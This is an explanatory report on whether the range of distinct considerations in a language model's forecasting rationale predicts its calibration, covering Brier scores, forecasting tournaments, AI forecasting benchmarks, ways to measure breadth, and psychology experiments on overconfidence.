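# Does the range of considerations in a model's reasoning predict its calibration?

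## What calibration is and what the question asks

A probability forecast gives a number for how likely an event is, and forecasters often add a rationale, a written explanation of how they arrived at that number. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make such forecasts too, and they usually write out a longer reasoning trace before answering. Readers often have no track record to check a forecast against, so they have to judge it mostly by the rationale or reasoning trace.

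Suppose two models each give an 80% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate at its next meeting. The first gives one reason, that inflation has fallen for three months. The second gives the same reason and adds that wages are still rising fast, that two members of the rate committee have publicly asked to wait, that the bank cut at seven of the last ten meetings that followed a similar fall in inflation, and that futures prices point to a cut. The second answer therefore contains five considerations, meaning distinct reasons, pieces of evidence, scenarios or comparisons that bear on whether the event will happen.

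The hypothesis is that the second 80% deserves more trust. People who forecast well tend to write this way, weighing conflicting views and looking up comparable past cases, and the same might hold for models. If it does, a reader could use the breadth of a model's reasoning, meaning the range of distinct considerations in it, to judge how far to rely on the final number. Breadth is different from length. The first model could write a page about inflation and still offer only one consideration, though it takes some care to decide where one consideration stops and the next begins. "Trust" is vaguer, and can mean at least two things that don't always go together.

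### Calibration, refinement and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance, about eighty of them should happen. If only sixty-five do, the forecaster is overconfident, meaning the stated probabilities are closer to 0 or 100% than the frequencies justify.

A forecaster can be calibrated with little skill. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. They lack refinement, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Some papers call it resolution.

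The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts, depends on both. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The rule is "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some researchers add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, the event happening and not happening, which doubles every score. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) uses this version, so a 75% forecast of something that then occurs scores 0.125 on its scale and 0.0625 on the one used here.

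The score splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + outcome uncertainty

The parts are calculated by grouping forecasts that share a stated probability. In each group, p is the stated probability and f is the share of events that happened. The share that happened across all groups is b. Calibration error is the average of (p − f)², with each group weighted by its size. Refinement is the average of (f − b)², weighted the same way. Outcome uncertainty is b(1 − b), which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

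To derive the identity, first take the average squared gap between forecast and outcome within a group. It equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f), where (p − f)² is the squared error in the forecast and f(1 − f) is the scatter that would remain even if the forecast were right. Then average f(1 − f) across the groups. The result is b(1 − b) minus the refinement term, because there is less scatter within groups when the groups differ more from one another.

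Two forecasters predict the same ten events, three of which happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 30% chance. Forecaster B gives a 70% chance to each of four events, including the three that happen, and a 10% chance to each of the other six.

| | Calibration error | Refinement | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Forecaster B | 0.007 | 0.135 | 0.21 | 0.082 |

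B said 70% for events that happened 75% of the time and 10% for events that never happened, which gives a calibration error of (4 × 0.05² + 6 × 0.10²) ÷ 10 = 0.007. B's refinement, which depends on how far those frequencies are from the overall 30%, is (4 × 0.45² + 6 × 0.30²) ÷ 10 = 0.135. So B is less well calibrated than A but far more accurate. B is also underconfident, since both numbers should have been more extreme. At least one AI forecasting agent has been found to be well calibrated but inaccurate, like A.

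### What it would mean for breadth to predict calibration

A single forecast cannot be calibrated. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a central bank will change its rate, and the bank leaves it alone. That does not show that 80% was wrong, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. So it does not quite make sense to say that one forecast is well calibrated because its rationale is broad.

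Even ten events are too few to measure calibration reliably. B made four forecasts of 70%, and the share that came true could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so a perfect match was impossible. If all of B's probabilities had been exactly right, chance would still have produced a calibration error of 0.03 on average, more than four times B's actual error, so B's result is partly luck. Serious checks of calibration therefore need many forecasts. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four collective forecasting platforms. It reports that the forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

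The claim that breadth predicts calibration has to be about groups of forecasts. Testing it means sorting many of a model's forecasts by how broad the reasoning was, then comparing stated probabilities with frequencies in each group. Suppose a model makes 800 forecasts of 80%, half with narrow reasoning and half with broad. If 65% of the events in the narrow group happened and 78% of those in the broad group, breadth would predict calibration, and a reader could reasonably lower a narrowly argued 80%. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide with 400 forecasts in each group. If 72% happened in both groups, the model would be overconfident, but breadth would not help predict when.

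No study seems to have done this sorting for the number of distinct considerations in a language model's reasoning. Most of the research tests whether certain features of a text are associated with better Brier scores. Those results are about accuracy, and they can mislead about calibration in either direction.

Suppose A always gives one reason and B always gives five. Breadth is then associated with better accuracy but slightly worse calibration, because all of B's advantage lies in refinement. Or suppose a single model gives more reasons when a question is hard. On questions where half the events happen and nobody can tell which, the best available forecast is 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25. On questions where 2% of the events happen, a flat 2% forecast scores about 0.02. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the score is more than ten times as bad on the hard questions,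 where the reasoning is broader. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that broad reasoning is a sign of worse forecasts.

Someone choosing between forecasters should mostly want accuracy. The hypothesis is meant to help a reader who has a single forecast of 80% and needs to know about calibration to decide whether to treat it as 80% or as 65%.

### Tournaments and superforecasters

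Much of what researchers know about good human forecasting comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same future events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The best-known tournament began in 2011, when IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, had five university-based groups compete to forecast world events most accurately. Mellers and colleagues belonged to the Good Judgment Project, the group that won in both of the first two years. Their paper covers 743 participants, 199 events and more than 150,000 forecasts.

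Skill was surprisingly consistent over time, which counts against the view that good political forecasts are mostly luck. More accurate forecasters scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and they deliberated longer and revised their forecasts more often. The researchers also randomly assigned people to training in probabilistic reasoning and to teams that debated evidence and shared their reasoning. Both improved accuracy. Because assignment was random, these two findings are stronger evidence than the correlations with forecasters' traits and habits. The training included starting from a comparison class, which is a set of similar past cases used to estimate a base rate. The second model did this with its ten earlier meetings.

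The project called its top performers, roughly the best 2% each year, "superforecasters". Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, now sells forecasts by superforecasters.

Nearly all of these results concern accuracy. The finding closest to calibration is an older one that Mellers and colleagues recount. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, had earlier divided political experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones, and found that the foxes were less prone to overconfidence. This is probably the nearest human precedent for the hypothesis about models, but it concerns people's habits of thought, and someone who combines many ideas can still write down only one reason.

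### Where AI forecasters stand

An AI forecasting system usually consists of one or more language models and software that searches for information and combines the results. A system from the company Cassi AI, for example, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, filters out anything stale or irrelevant, and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

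Such systems have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems against superforecasters. When the best models were still 0.017 Brier points behind them, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected a tie for November 2026, give or take a year. By July 2026 some observers thought AI systems had caught up. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that even a few top human forecasters were no longer confident of beating the AI systems.

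The Forecasting Research Institute answered that month with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Half the benchmark consists of "dataset questions", generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, where it helps that a machine can look up a lot of data. The other half consists of "market questions" from prediction platforms, which more often call for judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, the first time an AI system from a named developer had done so.

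Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, disputed the comparison a week later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. It also raised the possibility that models were copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw.

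The first objection is fair but limited, and the institute had warned that comparisons with 2024 forecasts grow less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. In August, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined copying in *The Copier Line*, testing 527 entries against the market price they had been shown. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too. As Dominus says, a forecast that resembles a price doesn't prove copying. But the possibility matters for any study of rationales, because a model that repeats a well-calibrated market price will be well calibrated however many considerations it lists.

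A second comparison avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Each season, the forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that the Pros had won by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935), down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot. The parity claim therefore looks roughly right for ordinary forecasting questions, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI now equals or beats top human performance on them. Parity is less settled for conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), on which experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters.

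These rankings all measure accuracy, so a system could match the superforecasters' score with a different mix of calibration and refinement. Some forecasters suspect that the machines are weaker on calibration. In a survey that the institute published in February, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster expected the last stretch to be "brutally hard for AI" because it would take excellent calibration and "knowing when not to be confident". The accuracy gap closed within months, but the worry about confidence has lasted longer. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, once argued that language models could not compete with the best people. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks they are close, but still "sometimes too confident in their reasoning".

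## How the range of considerations can be measured

To test whether breadth predicts calibration, a researcher has to sort forecasts by breadth, and so needs a number for it. There are several candidates, and they don't measure the same thing. It helps to try them on an example, so here is an invented rationale for the central bank forecast:

> Inflation has fallen for three months, and price rises are clearly slowing. The bank cut at seven of the last ten meetings after a similar fall. Futures prices also point to a cut. However, wages are still rising fast. I put the chance of a cut at 80%.

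Real rationales are often this short. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 55,463 rationales from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, and their median length was 35 words.

### Counting and weighting

The simplest measure is a count of distinct considerations. A coder (a person or a language model) splits the text into statements, drops any that don't bear on the event, merges those that make the same point and counts the rest. The example has five relevant statements, but the first two make the same point, since lower inflation means prices are rising more slowly, so the count is four.

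Merging is the least reliable step, because the coder has to decide how alike two statements must be to count as one consideration. One coder could argue that futures prices aren't a separate consideration, since traders set them partly by looking at inflation, which gives a count of three. Another could split the sentence about past meetings into a frequency and a claim that those meetings resemble this one, which gives five. Both readings are defensible, so a count is hard to interpret without its coding rules and a measure of how often two coders agree. Software that only matches words can't resolve the disagreement. Measures based on word sequences capture only surface variation, as Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, and the two statements about inflation have no words in common.

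A plain count also gives a passing remark the same standing as the main argument. The effective number corrects for this:

N = exp(−Σ w ln w)

Here w is each consideration's share of the total weight. The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which is larger when the weight is spread more evenly. If a text has four equally weighted considerations, each w is 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, and N is 4. If the weights are instead 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and N is about 2.6, so the text is only about as broad as one with two or three equally weighted considerations, even though it names four.

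Ecologists use the same formula to measure the effective number of species in a habitat. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a system with a Hill number of h is as diverse as one with h equally common species. This makes the scale easy to read and its ratios meaningful. For example, a text with four equally weighted considerations scores twice as high as a text with two.

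One way to set the weights is to use each consideration's share of the statements. In the example, inflation gets two fifths and the others a fifth each, so N is 3.8, slightly below the count of four because one point appears twice. The gap would be larger for a reasoning trace with seven statements about inflation and one about each of three other considerations, which would score 2.6. This method is easy to apply, but it assumes that the space a consideration takes up reflects its importance. Another option is to ask the forecaster for the weights, though neither method shows how much each consideration actually influenced the forecast. If the forecaster in the example said that the record of past meetings had supplied 70% of the case and the rest 10% each, N would fall to 2.6 with no change to the text.

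The formula also assumes that considerations are completely different from one another once the coder has merged the duplicates. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) drops that assumption. The researcher gives every pair of considerations a similarity between 0 and 1, puts these values in a matrix and divides it by the number of considerations. The matrix's eigenvalues, which add up to 1, then replace the weights in the formula. Two unrelated considerations score 2 and two identical ones score 1. If their similarity is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75. The coder no longer has to decide whether to merge two similar statements or count them separately.

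The remaining difficulty is getting the similarity values, which researchers usually take from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Su and colleagues catalogued 21 diversity measures that use embeddings and found that they can give substantially different scores for the same data. They divided diversity into the number of categories, how evenly the items are spread among them, and how different the categories are. The last was the hardest to measure. Graph Entropy did best in their tests, but those used sets of 10,000 items, so it may not suit a rationale with four considerations. Embeddings also pose a problem specific to forecasting, because they would probably place "wages are rising fast" close to "wages are barely rising", although the two would move a forecast in opposite directions.

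### Reasons for and against

Direction can be measured separately. A simple measure of balance is 1 − |F − A| ÷ (F + A), where F is the number of considerations in favour of the event and A is the number against it. It is 0 when all the reasons point the same way and 1 when the two sides are equal. The example has three reasons for a cut and one against, so its balance is 0.5. Replacing the counts with the forecaster's own weights, 0.9 and 0.1, lowers the balance to 0.2.

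Balance doesn't measure range, because a text with one reason on each side gets the same maximum score of 1 as a text with ten on each side. A bigger problem is that evidence is often lopsided. A forecaster who rightly gives an event a 2% chance should have mostly reasons against it. Balanced texts will therefore tend to have forecasts near 50%, where there is little or no room for overconfidence. A study that sorted forecasts by balance could then find better calibration among the balanced ones only because their probabilities were less extreme. To avoid this, it would have to compare forecasts with similar stated probabilities.

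Psychologists have a more elaborate scale from the 1960s, called integrative complexity. It runs from 1 to 7, and Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues describe the levels in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. Level 1 is one-dimensional, right-or-wrong reasoning. At level 2 the writer implicitly acknowledges that views differ, and at level 3 explicitly develops at least two perspectives. At level 4 the writer implies connections between perspectives, and at level 5 states them. At level 6 the writer implies higher-order connections, and at level 7 explicitly integrates complex interactions or trade-offs. A human coder would probably give the example a 2, because it mentions wages without saying why they matter, and adding ten more reasons for a cut wouldn't raise that score.

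Hand scoring is slow and requires trained scorers. Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019) trained a machine-learning classifier to score text automatically, but the large forecasting studies have used AutoIC, an older program with a dictionary of more than 3,500 root words and phrases. A text starts with a score of 1, and a phrase such as "on the other hand" adds two points. Phrases that mark separate perspectives can't raise the score above 3. A higher score requires phrases that suggest a connection, such as "proportional to".

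Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues give two real rationales on whether North Korea would test a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. The first forecaster pointed to launches that May, saw no sign of a slowdown and thought the regime wanted to show its independence. This rationale scored 1.5 on AutoIC. The second forecaster described a cycle of sanctions, provocation and aid, and suggested that a distracted American president might tempt the regime to seek attention, but added that too much attention could cause trouble with China. This rationale scored 4. The first forecaster gave several reasons, but all of them were reasons to expect a test. The second rationale is also about twice as long.

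AutoIC also scores two components separately, according to its developers' *Automated Integrative Complexity* page at the University of Montana. Dialectical complexity is the degree to which a text weighs conflicting perspectives, typically signaled by words like "however". Elaborative complexity is the degree to which it accumulates reasons for one conclusion, signaled by phrases like "in addition". The separate scores are useful here because a plain count of reasons combines both kinds.

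A dictionary measures wording, so it can miss a consideration that is phrased differently. If the example said "Fast wage growth argues against a cut", it would raise the same consideration without the "however". AutoIC's developers report that its scores correlate with those of trained human scorers at about .7 to .8 for whole documents but only about .5 for single paragraphs. Most forecasting rationales are a paragraph or less.

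### Comparison classes

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues built a classifier to detect one valuable kind of consideration, the comparison class, rather than measure the whole range. They took 100 questions from a 2019 IARPA tournament and chose two rationales for each, one that used a comparison class and one that didn't. Pairing the rationales by question made the classifier less likely to treat a topic word such as "gold" as a sign of a comparison class. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the words in these 200 rationales. It estimates the probability that a new rationale contains a comparison class.

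Words such as "year", "month", "last", "average" and "than" were among the most predictive. The example would probably score high because it contains "last ten meetings". But "three months" might also raise its score, even though the sentence containing that phrase has no comparison class. As a check, one of the researchers graded more than 300 further rationales from 0 to 3 without seeing the classifier's output, and the two sets of scores correlated at .52. That agreement is decent for averaging over many texts but rather weak for judging a single one. The classifier's output also doesn't depend on whether the comparison class is a good one. Ten meetings from a period of much higher interest rates could be a poor guide to the next one, but the words would be the same.

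### Explanation Quality Markers

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues had a language model look for sixty reasoning patterns at once, which they call Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs). Each has a short definition in ordinary English. For instance, *Scenario Reasoning* means presenting several possible futures that could affect the outcome, and *Simplification Bias* means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view. The researchers recorded beforehand whether they expected each pattern to go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither.

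For each rationale, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the forecasting question, the rules for resolving it, the forecast, the rationale and all sixty definitions. In a single call, it scored every pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for incomplete or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. Scoring all the rationales cost about $400.

The researchers dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. One was *Fermi Breakdown*, which means splitting a problem into smaller ones and combining the answers. It might be much more common in text from a model, so anyone applying the method to models should check which patterns to keep. The researchers combined the other fifty patterns with LASSO regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors, many of them to zero. They fitted the regression to forecast accuracy on four fifths of the questions, used it to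 score the rationales on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every rationale had a score.

The composite score is therefore a prediction of accuracy, and a broad rationale can score poorly on it. Only 19 of the fifty patterns kept a coefficient in the version for single forecasts. The two largest coefficients were for a forecast that matches its rationale, which raises the score, and for extreme confidence, which lowers it. GPT-4o also saw the stated probability, so the score does not depend on the text alone. This complicates a test of calibration, because the reader already has the probability and wants to know what the text adds.

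Another measure is the number of patterns a rationale shows, which averaged 10.7. But the list of patterns includes faults, such as relying on gut feeling, and points of style, such as writing in the first person. The count can also differ from the number of considerations, because one sentence can show several patterns and five considerations of the same type may all fall under one. The patterns closest to breadth are probably *Scenario Reasoning*, *Dialectical Reasoning* and *Elaborative Reasoning*. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues describe the last two as preliminary indicators rather than a full version of the seven-point scale.

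The scores are moderately reliable. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same rationales, it agreed with GPT-4o at κ = .59. Cohen's κ (kappa) is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The models agreed 82% of the time on the simpler question of whether a pattern was present at all. Agreement varied a lot between patterns, from above .60 for *Statistical Reasoning* to below .20 for some others, so a study that relies on one or two patterns can't use the overall figure as a measure of its reliability. Newer models might do better. Human judgments of quality can be even less consistent. When forecasters rated the usefulness of rationales from the same tournament on a five-point scale, their agreement was only .24, though that was a different task.

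Changing the prompt had little effect on the scores, except when the researchers asked about one pattern at a time. Shuffling the order of the patterns left 89.5% of GPT-4o's scores the same. When the researchers asked about each pattern separately, in a sample of 500 rationales, only 59.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 75.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed the same. GPT-4o then found clear evidence of a mismatch between the forecast and the rationale in 497 of the 500, which is not believable. The researchers think that seeing related patterns together helps a model tell them apart. Anyone who plans to ask a model for a single breadth score should first check its answers against hand-coded texts.

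### How far the measures disagree

The table gives hand-coded scores for the example and for two longer versions of it. One adds a reason for a cut: "Two committee members have also called for one." The other keeps the same reasons but develops the objection, which now ends "wages are still rising fast, and if firms pass that on, inflation will pick up again". Another coder might score integrative complexity a point or so higher or lower.

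| Measure | Original | Extra reason for a cut | Objection developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct considerations | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Effective number, weighted by statements | 3.8 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Balance of reasons (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Integrative complexity (1 to 7) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Comparison class present | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Dialectical Reasoning* (0 to 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the extra reason gives the rationale more considerations but makes it less balanced. Developing the objection doesn't change the count but doubles the integrative complexity score. The original already gets full marks for *Dialectical Reasoning* because it clearly acknowledges a factor that points the other way, but it scores near the bottom of the scale for integrative complexity. Two researchers could therefore each report a result about "broad" rationales and mean different kinds of text.

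None of the scales in the large studies of forecasting rationales simply counts considerations. Integrative complexity combines the number of perspectives with the connections between them, the comparison-class score covers one type of evidence, and the EQM composite is tuned to accuracy, so results from these scales can bear on the hypothesis only indirectly. A direct test should probably use the merged count, with the effective number alongside it, and report balance separately.

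### The problem of length

Longer texts have room for more considerations. In the 2019 tournament data, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues averaged the scores for each of 485 forecasters and found that word count correlated above .70 with the comparison-class score and with all three AutoIC scores. A correlation of .70 means that two measures share about half their variation, so ranking the forecasters by complexity largely meant ranking them by how much they wrote.

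In the same researchers' analysis of the Good Judgment Project's rationales, an extra hundred words went with about 0.7 more points of integrative complexity. After accounting for length, training and teamwork, being in a superforecaster team went with 0.11 more points, about the same difference as sixteen extra words.

The EQM method is less sensitive to length, but still affected by it. The number of patterns was 13.5 in a subset of rationales that averaged 133 words, compared with 10.7 in the full sample, which averaged 60 words. Length also seems to influence human readers, whose usefulness ratings for that subset correlated at .62 with the square root of word count.

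Dividing a breadth score by the number of words corrects poorly for length, because it penalises anyone who explains a point properly. The usual approach is to include word count in a regression. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues did this when they studied how training affects rationales, because trained forecasters wrote 42.5 words on average and untrained ones wrote 29.0. This can overcorrect, since someone who has thought of more considerations needs more words to write them down. Holding length constant therefore removes some real differences in breadth along with the effect of padding. Comparing only texts of similar length makes the result easier to interpret but has the same drawback.

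With language models the problem is likely to be worse, because a reasoning trace can run to many pages. A text that long will nearly always contain a "however", an alternative scenario and a past case, so scores from 0 to 2 would bunch at the top. Length affects a merged count less, since repeating a point doesn't raise it, and heavy repetition of one point lowers the effective number. Even so, users can choose how much reasoning many models do before answering, and researchers who mixed traces from different settings could easily mistake the effect of the setting for an effect of breadth.

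## Why considering more should reduce overconfidence, and when it should not

Even a perfect count of considerations would help a reader judge calibration only if the extra considerations moved the stated probability in the right direction. They can lower an overconfident 80% towards 65%, but they can also raise it to 95%. Psychologists studied both effects in people long before language models could forecast, and their experiments give some idea of when considering more should help.

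### Searching for contrary reasons

People who lean towards an answer tend to remember evidence for it and overlook evidence against it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested whether correcting this would make people less overconfident. They gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers answered ten questions in the ordinary way, choosing an answer and stating the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For ten more, they began by writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rating its strength. These are the results for the 68 who gave usable probabilities:

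| | Ordinary instructions | Listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (the gap between the two) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by about six points. Two came from lower stated probabilities and four from more correct answers, though the rise in correct answers could have been chance.

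The researchers then tested which reasons had helped. After choosing an answer, another 200 volunteers wrote down one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each, and then stated the probability that it was correct. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people think of those anyway. Writing a contradicting reason cut overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points and calibration error from 0.015 to 0.009. Writing one of each had no statistically significant effect.

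The evidence on whether it helps to write both supporting and contrary reasons is mixed. Calibration error fell by the same 0.006 in the group that wrote one reason of each kind, though less consistently. But a follow-up in which 44 people gave a reason for each answer before choosing found no improvement. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people wrote both kinds, the contrary reason often just qualified the supporting one. A contrary reason of that sort may therefore help less than an independent objection.

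These experiments changed people's instructions, whereas the hypothesis about models compares broad and narrow reasoning under the same instructions. The data from the first experiment are less encouraging for that hypothesis. Volunteers who listed reasons gave about three per question, and their confidence correlated at .28 with the number of reasons for the chosen answer but only −.07 with the number against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for contrary reasons lowered people's confidence in general, but that they still relied on supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. If models work the same way, asking for contrary reasons could improve their calibration even though a reader would learn almost nothing from counting those reasons.

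The request also has to be specific. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Telling people to consider the opposite, or giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious, reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Similarly, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less swayed by a suggested value if they listed arguments against it. Both results are about bias, so they support the mechanism but don't show that it improves calibration.

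### Combining estimates with different errors

Extra considerations can help even when none of them is an objection. Each one can serve as a cue that suggests its own probability. The record of past meetings might suggest a 70% chance of a rate cut, and futures prices 85%. Both estimates contain errors, and unless the errors are identical, they partly cancel in the average. If k cues have errors with variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

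σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the errors, which contains k terms of σ², one for each cue, and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides its variance by k², which gives σ²/k + (k − 1)ρσ²/k, and this rearranges to the formula. The table shows how much of the original variance remains after averaging.

| Number of cues | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
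|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Averaging four independent cues cuts the variance to a quarter, but averaging four cues with a correlation of 0.6 cuts it only to 0.7σ². Adding more cues with that correlation never brings the variance below 0.6σ², a level that just two cues with a correlation of 0.2 reach. A few considerations of very different kinds can therefore reduce the variance more than a long list of similar ones.

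Less noise should also mean less overconfidence. Suppose every event in a set has a 50% chance, but random noise in a forecaster's judgment makes half the forecasts 70% and half 30%. The events in both groups happen half the time, so the forecaster is overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.04. If the forecaster averages two independent judgments, half the forecasts become 50%, and the calibration error falls to 0.02. Calibration error in this example equals the variance of the noise, so the formula applies directly. Four cues with a correlation of 0.6 would reduce it only to 0.028. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the cues share, so if every cue is ten points too high, the average will be too.

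One person can supply both estimates if the second draws on different knowledge. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, call this dialectical bootstrapping. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, twice. About half simply estimated again. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new one. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by 0.3% for students who simply estimated again and by 4.1% for those who looked for reasons. Averaging with another student's estimate reduced it by 7.1%. Errors cancel when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the true date, which happened 7.9%, 13.6% and 17.6% of the time, respectively.

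However, the benefit of looking for reasons may not be real. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis noted that students who just tried again repeated their first date 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students who looked for reasons. A repeated date counts as zero improvement. Because Herzog and Hertwig took each student's median improvement, most students who just tried again scored exactly zero. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, both groups improved by 5.1 years from a starting error of about 131 years.

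Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the advantage depends on the measure of accuracy. They saw no reason to exclude people's reluctance to change their answers, since the method was partly meant to overcome it. So averaging two estimates from the same person seems to help, but it is unclear how much the search for reasons adds.

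### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasters often add up their reasons instead of averaging them, so each new reason makes them more confident. Sometimes that is correct. Suppose a forecaster gives a rate cut a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, and then reads in a newspaper that a central bank official expects one. If such a report is three times as likely when a cut is coming as when it isn't, the odds triple under Bayes' theorem to 3 to 1, or 75%.

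Two more newspapers then carry the same story. If the three newspapers have independent and equally informative sources, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%. But if all three journalists spoke to the same official, and would have printed whatever the official told them, the second and third reports add nothing and the probability is still 75%. A forecaster who treats such reports as independent will say 96% for events that happen 75% of the time.

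Averaging leads to the opposite mistake. Each report alone supports 75%, so the average is 75%, which is right if all three reports come from one source but much too cautious if they are independent. The correct probability therefore depends on how the reasons are related, and a list of reasons often doesn't include that information.

Partial overlap is harder to spot. If the cues' errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ, k cues are worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, so four cues with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.4. If each of the four would justify odds of 3 to 1 by itself, together they justify about 4.8 to 1, or 83%. Multiplying the odds as if the cues were independent gives 81 to 1, or 99%. A coder would probably count four distinct considerations whether or not their errors were correlated, because coders merge only repeated points.

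In a classic experiment by Stuart Oskamp (1965), subjects read a case study in four parts. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, they grew more confident with each part although their accuracy didn't improve significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. This doesn't prove that they counted the same evidence twice, since they could also have misread new evidence. But it suggests that taking in more information isn't enough to make someone better calibrated.

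### Adding irrelevant details

Considerations that have no bearing on the event can still change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster would say 80% from past meetings alone, but says 70% after also noting that the bank has a new website and that the meeting falls on a Thursday. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated it in 1981 by asking participants to predict people's behaviour. Participants gave less weight to a useful clue, the category a person belonged to, when they also received facts about the person that had no predictive value.

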